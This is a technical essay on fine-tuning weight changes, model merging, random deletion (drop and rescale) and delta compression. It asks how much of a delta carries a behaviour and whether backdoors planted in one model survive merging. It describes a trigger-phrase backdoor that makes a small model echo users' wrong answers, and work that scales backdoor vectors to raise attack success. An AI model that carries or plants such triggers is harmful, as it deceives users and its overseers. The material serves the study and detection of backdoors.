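# Redundancy in Fine-Tuning Weight Changes and Backdoors That Survive Model Merging

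## Fine-tuning deltas, model merging and backdoors

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a general-purpose neural network to a narrower job. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and most of the changes are tiny. Two fine-tuned copies of the same network have the same layout, so people can add their changes together. This is called model merging, and it often produces a working model with some of the skills of both. Merging also adds in the changes behind any hidden behaviour that somebody planted in one of the copies. Whether that behaviour survives depends partly on how large it is, but "large" has several meanings here, and the behaviour can be large in one sense and small in another.

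The base model is the network before fine-tuning. For a language model, it has usually been trained on an enormous body of text. A developer then trains it further on, say, worked mathematics problems, which produces a second set of weights, equal in number and in the same order. The delta is the result of subtracting each base weight from the corresponding fine-tuned weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called deltas "task vectors" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, and the term is still common among people who merge models.

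Here is a network of four weights, fine-tuned once into model A and once into model B:

| Weight | Base | Model A | Delta A | Model B | Delta B | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.501 | +0.001 | 0.502 | +0.002 | 0.5015 |
| 2 | −1.200 | −1.202 | −0.002 | −1.199 | +0.001 | −1.2005 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.031 | +0.001 | 0.029 | −0.001 | 0.0300 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.799 | −0.001 | 0.799 | −0.001 | 0.7990 |

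The numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the deltas from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) were mostly within 0.002 in the language models it examined.

### Merging by addition

The simplest recipe for merging, task arithmetic, is one line:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (delta₁ + delta₂ + … + deltaₙ)

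The factor λ is the merging coefficient. With a single delta and λ = 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. With n deltas and λ = 1/n, it returns the plain average of the n models, shown for n = 2 in the last column of the table. Fine-tuning changed weight 4 by the same amount in both models, so the average keeps the whole change. It changed weight 3 in opposite directions, so the changes cancel. A change made in only one model is reduced to half strength in an average of two models and to a tenth in an average of ten. To survive averaging, a backdoor planted in one of ten models must therefore still work when the weight changes unique to that model are at a tenth of their original strength.

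Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, a family of models that classify images by matching them to text labels. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, such as classifying satellite photographs and traffic signs, and measured each merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. Merging two deltas gave 98.9% on average, and merging all eight gave 91.2% at best.

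Subtracting deltas also worked. Subtracting each task's delta from the largest CLIP model lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. The researchers also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting delta from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text.

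In a control experiment, Ilharco and colleagues replaced the delta with a random vector that matched its magnitude in every layer. Target accuracy on the image tasks stayed at 60.9%, and toxic outputs stayed at 4.8%. So depending on its direction, a weight change of a given magnitude can encode a whole skill or have almost no effect.

All of these models came from the same base, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives two reasons why that helps. First, the order of the internal units is arbitrary in networks trained from scratch, so averaging two of them blends unrelated units, whereas fine-tuning from a common base preserves the order. Second, fine-tuned copies lie close together, which limits how much averaging can raise the loss (the training error). If L bounds how sharply the loss can curve, and both models have roughly finished training,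 then the loss of their average exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between the two models' weights.

That upper limit on harm doesn't guarantee a good merge. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four recent language models, collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, and compared six merging methods. Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, was the only one that reliably produced gains, generally below 1%. Some combinations of tasks collapse when merged. In the survey *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) conclude that theory can't yet predict when merging will succeed.

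Much also depends on λ, which developers usually pick by testing candidate values on held-out data, often with one value shared by all the deltas. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Broader Look at Model Merging* that every candidate in such a search is a weighted sum of the same few deltas. When they continued ordinary training from the merged model, accuracy on nine image tasks rose by 9 to 20 points, and nearly all of the change in the weights was in directions that no choice of coefficients could have reached. Plain merging only rescales and adds the deltas, with no later training step to remove anything unwanted that one of them carries.

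### Backdoors

This worry matters mainly because much of the appeal of merging is reusing models that strangers have trained. Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosted more than two million models by June 2026, according to Cai and colleagues.

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with a classifier that read handwritten digits correctly unless the image had a small mark in the corner. They also found a first hint that backdoors can survive later changes to the weights. After they retrained a backdoored classifier of American street signs on Swedish ones, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

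*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor in a small language model. The model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the user says "I think the capital of Peru is Quito", for example, it learns to reply "Lima". In a fraction of the training examples, a short fixed phrase precedes the question, and there the model learns to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model agrees with the user's suggestion when the phrase is present and behaves normally when it is absent, and its normal answers don't reveal the phrase.

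The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the planted response. In Khilar's example, the planted response is to repeat the user's wrong suggestion, and a working backdoor scores close to 1.00. A model that always agreed with the user would score 1.00 too, so Khilar also tracks clean accuracy, the share of questions without the trigger that the model answers correctly. With a well-hidden backdoor, clean accuracy stays at about 0.88. For merging, the relevant attack success rate is the merged model's, which may be far lower than that of the model the attacker released.

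### Four measures of size

How large is the weight change that carries a behaviour like this one? Call it the behaviour's footprint. There are at least four ways to measure it:

- the count of weights that must change
- the rank of the change
- its strength, meaning how far the weights must move
- the number of bits needed to write the change down.

A model's weights are stored in matrices, and the rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row. Adding a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix shifts the output along one direction, by an amount that depends on how strongly the input matches one pattern.

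Two small deltas, with entries in thousandths, show how count and rank can disagree:

```
P =   2   1   2        Q =   4   0   0
      4   2   4              0   4   0
     -4  -2  -4              0   0   7
```

P changes all nine weights but has rank one, because its second row is twice the first and its third is minus twice the first. Q changes only three weights but has rank three, the maximum. P is therefore the larger change by count but the smaller by rank. Both have a strength of 9 by the usual measure, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying either matrix by ten makes its strength ten times larger but doesn't change its count or rank.

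The mismatch between a change's rank and the number of entries it alters can be greater in larger matrices. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one change can alter all 16.8 million entries, yet two lists of 4,096 numbers describe it completely. A change to every diagonal entry and no others alters only 4,096 entries but has full rank.

A LoRA adapter leaves the base weights frozen and stores the update to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one with r columns and the other with r rows, so the update's rank can't exceed r. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA* and found that an r of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, where full rank is 12,288.

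Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs, tends to change far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The reinforcement learning updates still averaged over 99% of full rank in the four models whose rank the paper reports.

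The number of unchanged weights depends on how "unchanged" is defined. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format with about eight significant bits, so rounding erases small enough changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounts unchanged weights with a test that allows for this format. It puts the share at 36–92% after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, so the difference between the two methods remains, although the exact ranges change.

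In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that the share of weights left unchanged by fine-tuning depended on the precision at which they were stored. In a first round of fine-tuning with weights stored in the 16-bit format, 77–98% of them never changed. With weights stored at full precision, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. Measured rank also depends on the method used. Counting every direction with at least 1% of the strongest one's strength put one of Altaf's updates at 97% of full rank, whereas stable rank, which mostly reflects the strongest directions, put it at about 10%.

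Strength is more directly linked to merging, because λ changes only strength. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) took the difference in weights between a backdoored model and a clean one trained on the same task, and added it to the clean model at increasing scale. Attack success rose sharply while ordinary accuracy held steady, so a backdoor can be present in the weights but too weak to work.

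That leaves bits. Here the base model comes free, since whoever receives the update already has it, and only the addition needs describing. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, turn this into something measurable. They compress a trained LoRA adapter, load it back into the base model and check how much of the improvement is left:

retained gain = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L_raw)

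L₀ is the base model's loss on held-out data, L_raw is the loss with the full adapter, and Lᵣ is the loss with the compressed adapter. If fine-tuning lowered the loss from 2.0 to 1.0 and the compressed adapter gives 1.1, the retained gain is 0.9. The behavioural rate is the smallest stored size that keeps a set share of the gain, normally 90%. That size is sufficient with the compression method used, but a better method might need less.

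The number of bits needed to describe a delta also can't be inferred from the other measures. A delta filled with output from a random number generator changes practically every weight and has full rank, but anyone who has the generator can rebuild it from a seed of a few dozen bits.

### Small, or stored many times?

Yu and colleagues found that they could delete 90% of a delta's entries at random, and in some models 99%, scale up the rest, and lose little of what fine-tuning had taught. The two matrices above give a reason for caution in concluding from this that the trained behaviour was small. Anyone who knows that P has rank one can rebuild it from its first row and first column, because those five entries fix the other four. P's content is repeated across its entries because its rank is low. Q has fewer non-zero entries, but if any one of them is lost, it can't be recovered from the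 others.

If an engineer can delete most of a delta (the weight changes from fine-tuning) and keep the behaviour, the behaviour may need only a small change to the weights, or fine-tuning may have stored many copies of it. The difference matters to anyone worried about hidden goals in a trained model, because the two cases call for different searches.

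## Experiments that delete most of a delta

Drop and rescale (DARE) deletes a random part of a delta and scales up whatever is left. It needs no training data and no further training. Given a delta and a drop rate p, the steps are:

1. Go through the delta entry by entry and set each one to zero with probability p.
2. Multiply every surviving entry by 1/(1−p).
3. Add the result to the base weights.

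Delta A from the four-weight network above is +0.001, −0.002, +0.001, −0.001. With p = 0.5, random deletion might remove the first and last entries. The other two double, which gives 0, −0.004, +0.002, 0. Every entry is now wrong, but the expected value of each is still its original value. An entry d becomes d/(1−p) with probability 1−p and zero otherwise, so its expected value is (1−p) × d/(1−p) = d. Each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights, so many of the individual errors cancel (the next section gives the mathematics).

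Yu and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, tried drop rates from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, and then 99%. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, small text classifiers that they fine-tuned on eight language tasks. They also tested the Wizard models, which are Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code.

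At a 90% drop rate, most of these models performed about as well as before. At 99%, performance depended on model size. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, WizardMath-70B still did well, but the 7B and 13B versions failed.

Among the largest models, the instruction-following WizardLM-70B was an exception. It did much worse on its benchmark at a 90% drop rate, which did little harm to the 70B mathematics model or the 34B coding model. After seeing this result, Yu and colleagues guessed that following instructions is a broader task, for which more of the delta's entries have to work together. The result means that the highest safe drop rate depends on the behaviour as well as the model, so a pruned model that passes a mathematics test may have lost other abilities.

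### The controls

Deleting entries without rescaling leaves fewer entries and also weakens the whole change. Yu and colleagues separated these effects by comparing the internal activations of pruned and unpruned models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. With rescaling, the similarity stayed above 0.95 in every layer even at a 90% drop rate. Without it, the similarity in WizardMath-7B fell to about 0.85 at a 50% drop rate and 0.68 at 90%. Test scores without rescaling fell noticeably once the drop rate reached 30% or 40%. These models therefore depended much more on the overall strength of the change than on any particular entry.

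Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest entries instead of random ones. It did worse than drop and rescale in most comparisons, and the gap grew with the drop rate. Adding the rescaling step to magnitude pruning made its results even worse. At a 70% drop rate, rescaling lowered the 7B mathematics model's GSM8K score from 46.70 to 0.37, and the 7B coding model's score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 21.34 to 3.05.

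This makes sense because a random 30% of a delta's entries is a representative sample, so multiplying them by 3.3 roughly restores the total. The largest 30% account for much more than 30% of the total, so multiplying them by 3.3 overshoots it.

A third control applied deletion to the full fine-tuned weights instead of the delta. Here a 10% drop rate was enough to ruin the models:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After deleting 10% of full weights |
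|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-13B | GSM8K | 64.22 | 0.38 |
| WizardLM-13B | AlpacaEval (instructions) | 67.20 | 8.56 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | HumanEval | 63.41 | 0.00 |

So the redundancy is specific to the delta. These networks still work without nine tenths of the changes fine-tuning made, but not after losing a random tenth of their weights.

### Where random deletion fails

The clearest failure involves WizardCoder-Python-13B, which its developers fine-tuned from Code Llama. Code Llama is Llama 2 with additional training on 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Subtracting Code Llama's weights from WizardCoder's gives a delta whose entries are usually within 0.0002 of zero. Subtracting Llama 2's weights instead gives entries that are often larger than 0.01, because this delta also includes the changes from the additional training. When Yu and colleagues deleted 10% of the larger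 delta, the model's HumanEval score fell from 63.41 to 0.

Both calculations use the same model, with the same coding ability, and differ only in which base model is subtracted from it. A drop rate is therefore a property of the two models being compared rather than of a behaviour. Yu and colleagues conclude that drop and rescale works when most entries in the delta are within about 0.002 of zero and may fail when they are larger.

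The drop rate can also be too high. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, fine-tuned BERT and deleted 99% of the delta. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 56.24 to 4.25, where zero is no better than chance. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, accuracy fell from 90.25% to 51.00%, which is about chance. Scores on two other tasks fell by only five or six points. Three 7B mathematics models scored between 55 and 66 on GSM8K with their full deltas, between 37 and 58 at a 95% drop rate, and zero at 99%.

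It would be natural to conclude that the remaining 1% of entries no longer contained the skill. But Deng and colleagues recovered most of it by changing one number. At a 99% drop rate, the standard procedure multiplies the survivors by 100. This keeps each layer's output right on average, but it also amplifies the random error that comes from having so few entries left. The best factor turned out to be about 56 for CoLA and about 30 for SST-2. These are the BERT scores at a 99% drop rate, with the factor tuned on labelled validation examples:

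| Task | No deletion | Standard factor | One tuned factor | Tuned factor for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 56.24 | 4.25 | 48.96 | 53.12 |
| SST-2 | 90.25 | 51.00 | 85.64 | 89.60 |

Labels help in choosing the scaling factor but aren't essential. Choosing the factor that least disturbed the network's final-layer output on a single batch of text brought the CoLA score back to 45.20, or 51.70 with a separate factor for each layer. The 7B mathematics models recovered only partly, from zero to between 20 and 36. When a model fails after deletion, the information may therefore be gone, or the surviving entries may just be scaled incorrectly.

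Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the base weights, which keeps the delta small. BERT trained this way scored 59.27 on CoLA before deletion and 57.24 after losing 99% of its delta, with the standard factor. A stronger penalty let them delete up to 99.9% with a minor loss in performance. The penalty can lower the score before any deletion, as it did for RoBERTa, which scored 62.10 on CoLA without it and 59.27 with it.

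I take this to be the most important result in the paper for anyone who wants to use drop rates to measure behaviours.

Deleting 99% of one CoLA delta destroyed it, but the same deletion barely affected another, even though both had given the same network about equal performance on the task. The results differed because of how the network was trained.

A LoRA adapter is already compact, so its parameters may be less redundant. When Deng and colleagues pruned 90% of the parameters in BERT's adapters, SST-2 accuracy fell from 94.27% to 48.05% with the standard scaling factor. With a tuned factor, accuracy was 90.25%, so even here much of the loss came from incorrect scaling.

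### Keeping only the largest entries

Merging is another reason to delete entries, because a small change in one delta can cancel a more important change in another. To reduce this interference, TIES-Merging, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues introduced in 2023, first trims each delta by keeping a fixed share of its entries, those with the largest absolute values, and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately across the deltas and picks the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign.

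Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of each delta's entries caused almost no loss in average performance on the delta's own task. Unlike drop and rescale, this trimming leaves the remaining entries unchanged. It works because the largest entries account for a disproportionate share of the delta's strength.

Together, the two methods show that the behaviour doesn't depend on one particular small set of weights. Two independent random draws of 10% of a delta's entries have only about a tenth of their entries in common, yet keeping either draw usually preserves the behaviour. Keeping the largest entries also works, but they aren't necessary, since a random draw misses most of them.

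Trimming did less well when Yu and colleagues merged 13B Llama models. A merge of the instruction-following and mathematics models scored 66.34 on GSM8K with plain task arithmetic but only 15.77 with TIES-Merging. Applying drop and rescale to each delta before TIES-Merging raised this to 36.16. They suggest that the trimming step in TIES-Merging discards small entries that matter collectively. After drop and rescale, most entries are already zero, so trimming does less damage.

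For large deltas, however, the ranking of random deletion and magnitude pruning reverses. Deng and colleagues tested MetaMath-llema-7B, a mathematics model whose delta entries average 0.017 in size, after training on much larger datasets than the other 7B models. They also tried Wanda, a pruning method that ranks each entry by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. The GSM8K scores were:

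| Method | 0% deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 64.5 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 32.0 |
| Wanda | 64.5 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
| Random, no rescaling | 64.5 | 52.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drop and rescale | 64.5 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Half of this delta's entries could still be deleted, but only if they were chosen carefully. Random deletion fails here because removing or multiplying a large entry causes a large error.

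### Delta compression in 2025 and 2026

Large deltas have become more common since those experiments. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, including Qwen3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, with the older models that researchers used to develop earlier compression methods. The average size of a delta entry was 0.002 to 0.004 in the recent models and mostly below 0.0008 in the older ones.

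To find out why, they fine-tuned one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four different amounts of mathematics data with the same settings:

| Training examples | Average size of a delta entry | Entropy of the delta |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.000492 | 8.932 |
| 300,000 | 0.001052 | 9.348 |
| 5 million | 0.001489 | 9.617 |
| 14 million | 0.002147 | 9.839 |

Entropy measures how varied and unpredictable the entries are. Both columns rise with the amount of data, and existing compression methods performed worse as the values rose. But 140 times as many examples made the average entry only about 4.4 times as large.

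Li and colleagues then compared seven compression methods on five recent models. Most had to shrink the delta to an eighth of its original size. For a method that deletes entries, that means a drop rate of about 87.5%, which most of the models of 2023 could easily withstand. The losses below are averages over twelve benchmark results, as a share of what fine-tuning had gained (or of the whole score, for a vision-language model with no listed base score):

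| Method | Compressed size | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 1/8 | 86% |
| Magnitude pruning | 1/8 | 53% |
| Wanda | 1/8 | 52% |
| Low-rank approximation | 1/8 | 36% |
| BitDelta (one bit per entry) | 1/16 | 56% |
| Delta-CoMe (low rank, mixed precision) | 1/8 | 14% |
| D-QRELO | 1/8 | 6% |

If the random baseline leaves out rescaling, some of its 86% loss comes from weakening the delta, as in Yu and colleagues' control. But magnitude pruning, which doesn't depend on rescaling, also lost over half the gain. The finding that 90% of a delta can be deleted doesn't hold for these heavily trained models.

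D-QRELO still keeps 94% of the gain without deleting entries from the weight matrices. It first replaces every entry with its sign, multiplied by the average entry size in that matrix. It then subtracts this crude copy from the true delta and stores a low-rank approximation of the remainder. The signs alone lost 56% of the gain, and a low-rank approximation of the same size lost 59%. These deltas were therefore still highly compressible, although they were no longer sparse in any useful sense.

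*Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) combines low-rank structure with mixed precision and reports its largest advantage over rival methods when the delta is large. In *Skill Weaving*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) train all of a model's weights for each skill, then compress the delta. They point out that sparsity alone brings little benefit when running a model on current hardware, which is a practical reason to prefer other forms of compression.

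### Reinforcement learning and rounding

After reinforcement learning, much of the stored delta is already zero before any deletion. One possible explanation is that training updates only a small subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues tested part of this idea by repeating the training from the same starting model, with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The retrained models did as well as the originals or better. One scored 72.2% on a mathematics benchmark, against 69.8% for the original, and another averaged 41.9 across several tests, against 40.3 for the original.

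The weights also ended up similar, with 90% to 94% matching to within 0.00001 and all matching to within 0.0001. The looser match is weak evidence, because at the learning rate used, a weight would need roughly 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001. The accuracy results are more convincing. They show that changing this subset of weights is enough, but not that ordinary training left the other weights unchanged.

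Rounding is another possible explanation. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that the smallest change that survives rounding is roughly 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.0004 for a weight of 0.1. At the paper's learning rate, one training step typically moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 130 steps in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value.

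Developers usually avoid losing these steps by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate, while the model runs on a rounded 16-bit copy. Miahi and Belilovsky found that at each step about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient (a signal to move), but about 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured six open-weight models and found that only 0.6–1.2% of stored values changed per step. Over a whole training run, more of the accumulated changes appear in the 16-bit copy.

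Without a master copy, rounding erases the changes instead of hiding them. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) examines this in robot-control models. In the part of one model that generates actions, 88% of the weights are larger than about 0.004, which is too large for an update of 0.00001 to change them. With a 32-bit master copy, at most 0.2% of that model's weights stayed unchanged in a step.

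A stored weight can therefore be unchanged for several reasons. Training may never have updated it, or the updates may have cancelled out. The accumulated change may still be too small to appear in the stored value, or rounding may have erased each update.

Two experiments suggest that hidden changes account for much of the apparent sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, most of the sparsity disappeared when the learning rate was raised. It also disappears when training is done entirely in 32-bit precision, a result that Miahi and Belilovsky credit to *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). Mukherjee and colleagues also treated differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, which accounts for some of the original count. With a tolerance a thousand times stricter, the unchanged share fell from 96% to 72% in the most extreme model, though it stayed at about 68% in another.

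Rounding is also only part of the explanation. If training pushed every weight steadily in one direction, the changes would accumulate in the master copy until every weight crossed a rounding boundary. *The Path Not Taken* compares five reinforcement learning runs from the same base model, with different data and algorithms. In the layer examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58, on a scale where identical sets score 1, against about 0.43 expected by chance. So training changes some weights more than others, and rounding exaggerates the difference.

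The hidden changes also affect learning. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that bfloat16 training needs more steps to reach a given reward than training in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing. Stochastic rounding closed this gap. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the hidden 32-bit value, so that small changes have some effect on average.

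The finished 16-bit model doesn't contain the hidden changes, though, so whatever it learned must come from the stored weights that differ from the base. The number of these weights is a valid upper limit on how many had to change, even if it's a poor guide to what happened during training.

### Does fine-tuning unlock abilities or add them?

Yu and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning unlocks abilities the base model already has rather than introducing new ones. Their main evidence is that deleting delta entries did little harm, while deleting full weights was catastrophic.

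That contrast doesn't establish the conclusion. Deleting a delta entry returns one weight to its base value, usually a move of less than 0.002, and even deleting the entire delta leaves a working base model. Deleting a full weight removes something the network uses for all of its language processing, and typically causes a far larger disturbance. Deleting full weights would break the model in the same way whether fine-tuning had unlocked its mathematical ability or created it. Redundancy doesn't show which of these happened either, because training could store something entirely new in many places.

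The size of the delta is only slightly better evidence. Code Llama's additional training on code produced large changes that didn't survive random deletion, which fits the idea that adding knowledge requires larger changes than drawing out what the model already knows. The increase in entropy measured by Li and colleagues also fits this idea. But Deng and colleagues made deltas much easier to prune, with similar accuracy, just by penalising distance from the base model. The size of a delta therefore depends partly on the training method.

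A stronger case for unlocking comes from reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues didn't study. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that a model trained this way learns from its own outputs. Training can reward an answer only if the model produces it, so it mostly raises the probability of answers that already had some chance of appearing. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, since the example answers can come from anywhere. Mukherjee and colleagues found a matching pattern in the weights. Supervised training on a model's own filtered answers left about 91% of stored weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Still, small shifts can add up over a long training run, and the final model may give answers that the base model would almost never have produced.

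A direct test would compare how often the fine-tuned model succeeds with how often the base model succeeds when given many attempts or a better prompt. Deletion experiments can't provide this comparison because they only compare a fine-tuned model with damaged copies of itself.

Fine-tuning that installs a backdoor can both unlock an existing ability and add something new. In Khilar's example, the base model could presumably already agree with a user's wrong suggestion, and fine-tuning made use of that ability. But the developer picked the trigger phrase arbitrarily, and nothing in the base model's earlier training connected that phrase with agreement, so fine-tuning had to add the connection, however few weights it took.

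## Why random deletion leaves behaviour intact

A linear layer computes each of its outputs by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the results. Most of a language model's weights do this job. Fine-tuning shifts each weight a little, so it shifts the output by a sum of small contributions:

change in output = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cⱼ = (change in weight j) × (input j)

Drop and rescale turns cⱼ into cⱼ/(1−p) with probability 1−p, and otherwise into zero. The average stays at cⱼ. The variance, which is the average squared distance from cⱼ, is:

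(1−p) × (cⱼ/(1−p))² − cⱼ² = p/(1−p) × cⱼ²

The method deletes each weight independently of the others, so the variances add up:

expected change in output = Σcⱼ

variance = p/(1−p) × Σcⱼ²

The square root of the variance gives the typical error. With n equal contributions, the typical error as a share of the original change is √(p/((1−p)n)), which shrinks as n grows:

| Equal contributions | 50% deleted | 90% deleted | 99% deleted |
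|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 15.5% |
| 256 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 62% |
| 16 | 25% | 75% | 249% |
| 1 | 100% | 300% | 995% |

In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, each linear output sums at least 4,096 inputs, so the top row is a realistic best case. In the bottom row, a 90% drop rate has a 90% chance of deleting the only contribution and a 10% chance of making it ten times too large.

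Yu and colleagues proved only that the expected output stays the same, and they call their proof rough. The expected output is correct in every row of the table, including the last, so it can't explain why deletion works. Deletion works because the errors of many small contributions mostly cancel. If a behaviour reliably survives random deletion, that is evidence that it depends on many weights rather than a few special ones.

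Real contributions are unequal, but the same formula works if n is replaced by an effective number:

N = (Σcⱼ)² / Σcⱼ²

When all contributions are equal, N equals n. If one weight supplies half of the total and 4,095 others share the rest equally, N is only about 4. The typical error at a 90% drop rate is then 150%.

Large inputs can have this effect even when the weight changes are all similar in size, because each contribution is a weight change multiplied by an input. Large language models have a few input dimensions with extremely large values. When Deng and colleagues removed the delta entries attached to one such dimension in MetaMath-llema-7B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.5% to 48.0%. When they removed those for another such dimension, accuracy was 65.5%, so a large input doesn't guarantee an important contribution.

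### Any 10%, or a particular 10%

In the deletion experiments, keeping almost any random 10% of a delta was enough to preserve the fine-tuned behaviour. This suggests that the behaviour is stored redundantly across the delta rather than concentrated in a particular 10% of it.

Models can also learn a task when most of their weights are frozen before training. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, used reinforcement learning to train only a random 1% of a model's weights. This matched or beat training all the weights in three models and two kinds of task. The random subsets overlapped little, about as much as expected by chance. This shows that many different subsets can hold the same skill, but not that a finished delta would survive 99% deletion, since training could adapt to the weights available.

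Grafting, as defined in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), tests a chosen subset of fine-tuned weights by copying them into the base model and leaving every other weight at its base value. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that about 0.01% of the weights can account for more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance. A random 0.01% would almost certainly fail, because about two thirds of outputs with 4,096 inputs would keep none of their fine-tuned weights.

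*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) uses an optimisation procedure to search for the set of grafted weights that performs best. This makes the 0.01% figure harder to interpret, because some of the skill may lie in which weights are selected rather than in the values fine-tuning gave them. Specifying which 10,000 of 100 million weights to keep takes roughly 147,000 bits, and the search uses the task to make that choice.

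A direct comparison of chosen and random subsets comes from Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*. They fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers in five settings and kept only one sixth of the weight changes in each tuned layer. One version kept the changes to two particular attention matrices (the value and output matrices), and the other kept a random sixth without rescaling. The figures are the share of the improvement in loss that each version retained:

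| Setting | Chosen attention weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 75% | 56% |
| Flowers | 63% | 34% |
| Satellite images | 82% | 61% |
| Aircraft | 50% | 28% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 48% | 26% |

So the choice of weights matters, although random weights also recover a good deal. But restoring those attention weights to their base values left accuracy on the charts unchanged at 98.46%. The chosen weights were therefore sufficient for most of the skill, but not necessary. Restoring them did cause some damage that accuracy didn't reflect, as the average margin between the correct class's score and its nearest rival's fell from 7.6 to 6.1.

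### Limits on the error, and the best scaling factor

A typical error says little about how bad an unlucky draw could be. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a limit that holds with high probability. For any small failure probability γ, the error stays within this limit with probability at least 1−γ:

|error| ≤ √Φ(p)/(1−p) × √(Σcⱼ²) × √(ln(2/γ))

where Φ(p) = (1−2p)/ln((1−p)/p)

Large errors are unlikely when the sum of the squared contributions is small, but the limit on the error loosens as the drop rate rises. With 4,096 equal contributions and a 90% drop rate, the limit guarantees an error below about 18% in at least 95% of draws. The actual error is below about 9% in 95% of draws.

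The theorem in the paper's main text gives a tighter limit for drop rates above 50% by replacing the first factor with √(2p/(1−p)). This limit matches the variance calculation and works well for many contributions of similar size, but it can fail when one or a few dominate. With a single contribution c and a 99% drop rate, the error is 99c in 1% of draws. For γ = 0.5%, the tighter limit is about 34c, so the error exceeds it twice as often as the theorem allows, while the looser limit above still holds.

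The researchers used a two-layer image classifier to test how the spread of weight changes affects deletion. A penalty on squared weight changes discourages large individual changes, while a penalty on absolute changes encourages a sparse delta with a few larger entries. As they predicted, random deletion worked better with the squared penalty. The absolute penalty helped methods that keep the most important entries.

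The limit also helps explain why large deltas are fragile. Doubling every entry of a delta leaves the relative error unchanged but doubles the absolute error passed to the rest of the network. Random deletion ruins MetaMath-llema-7B, where the average contribution is about 25 times as large as in MetaMath-7B.

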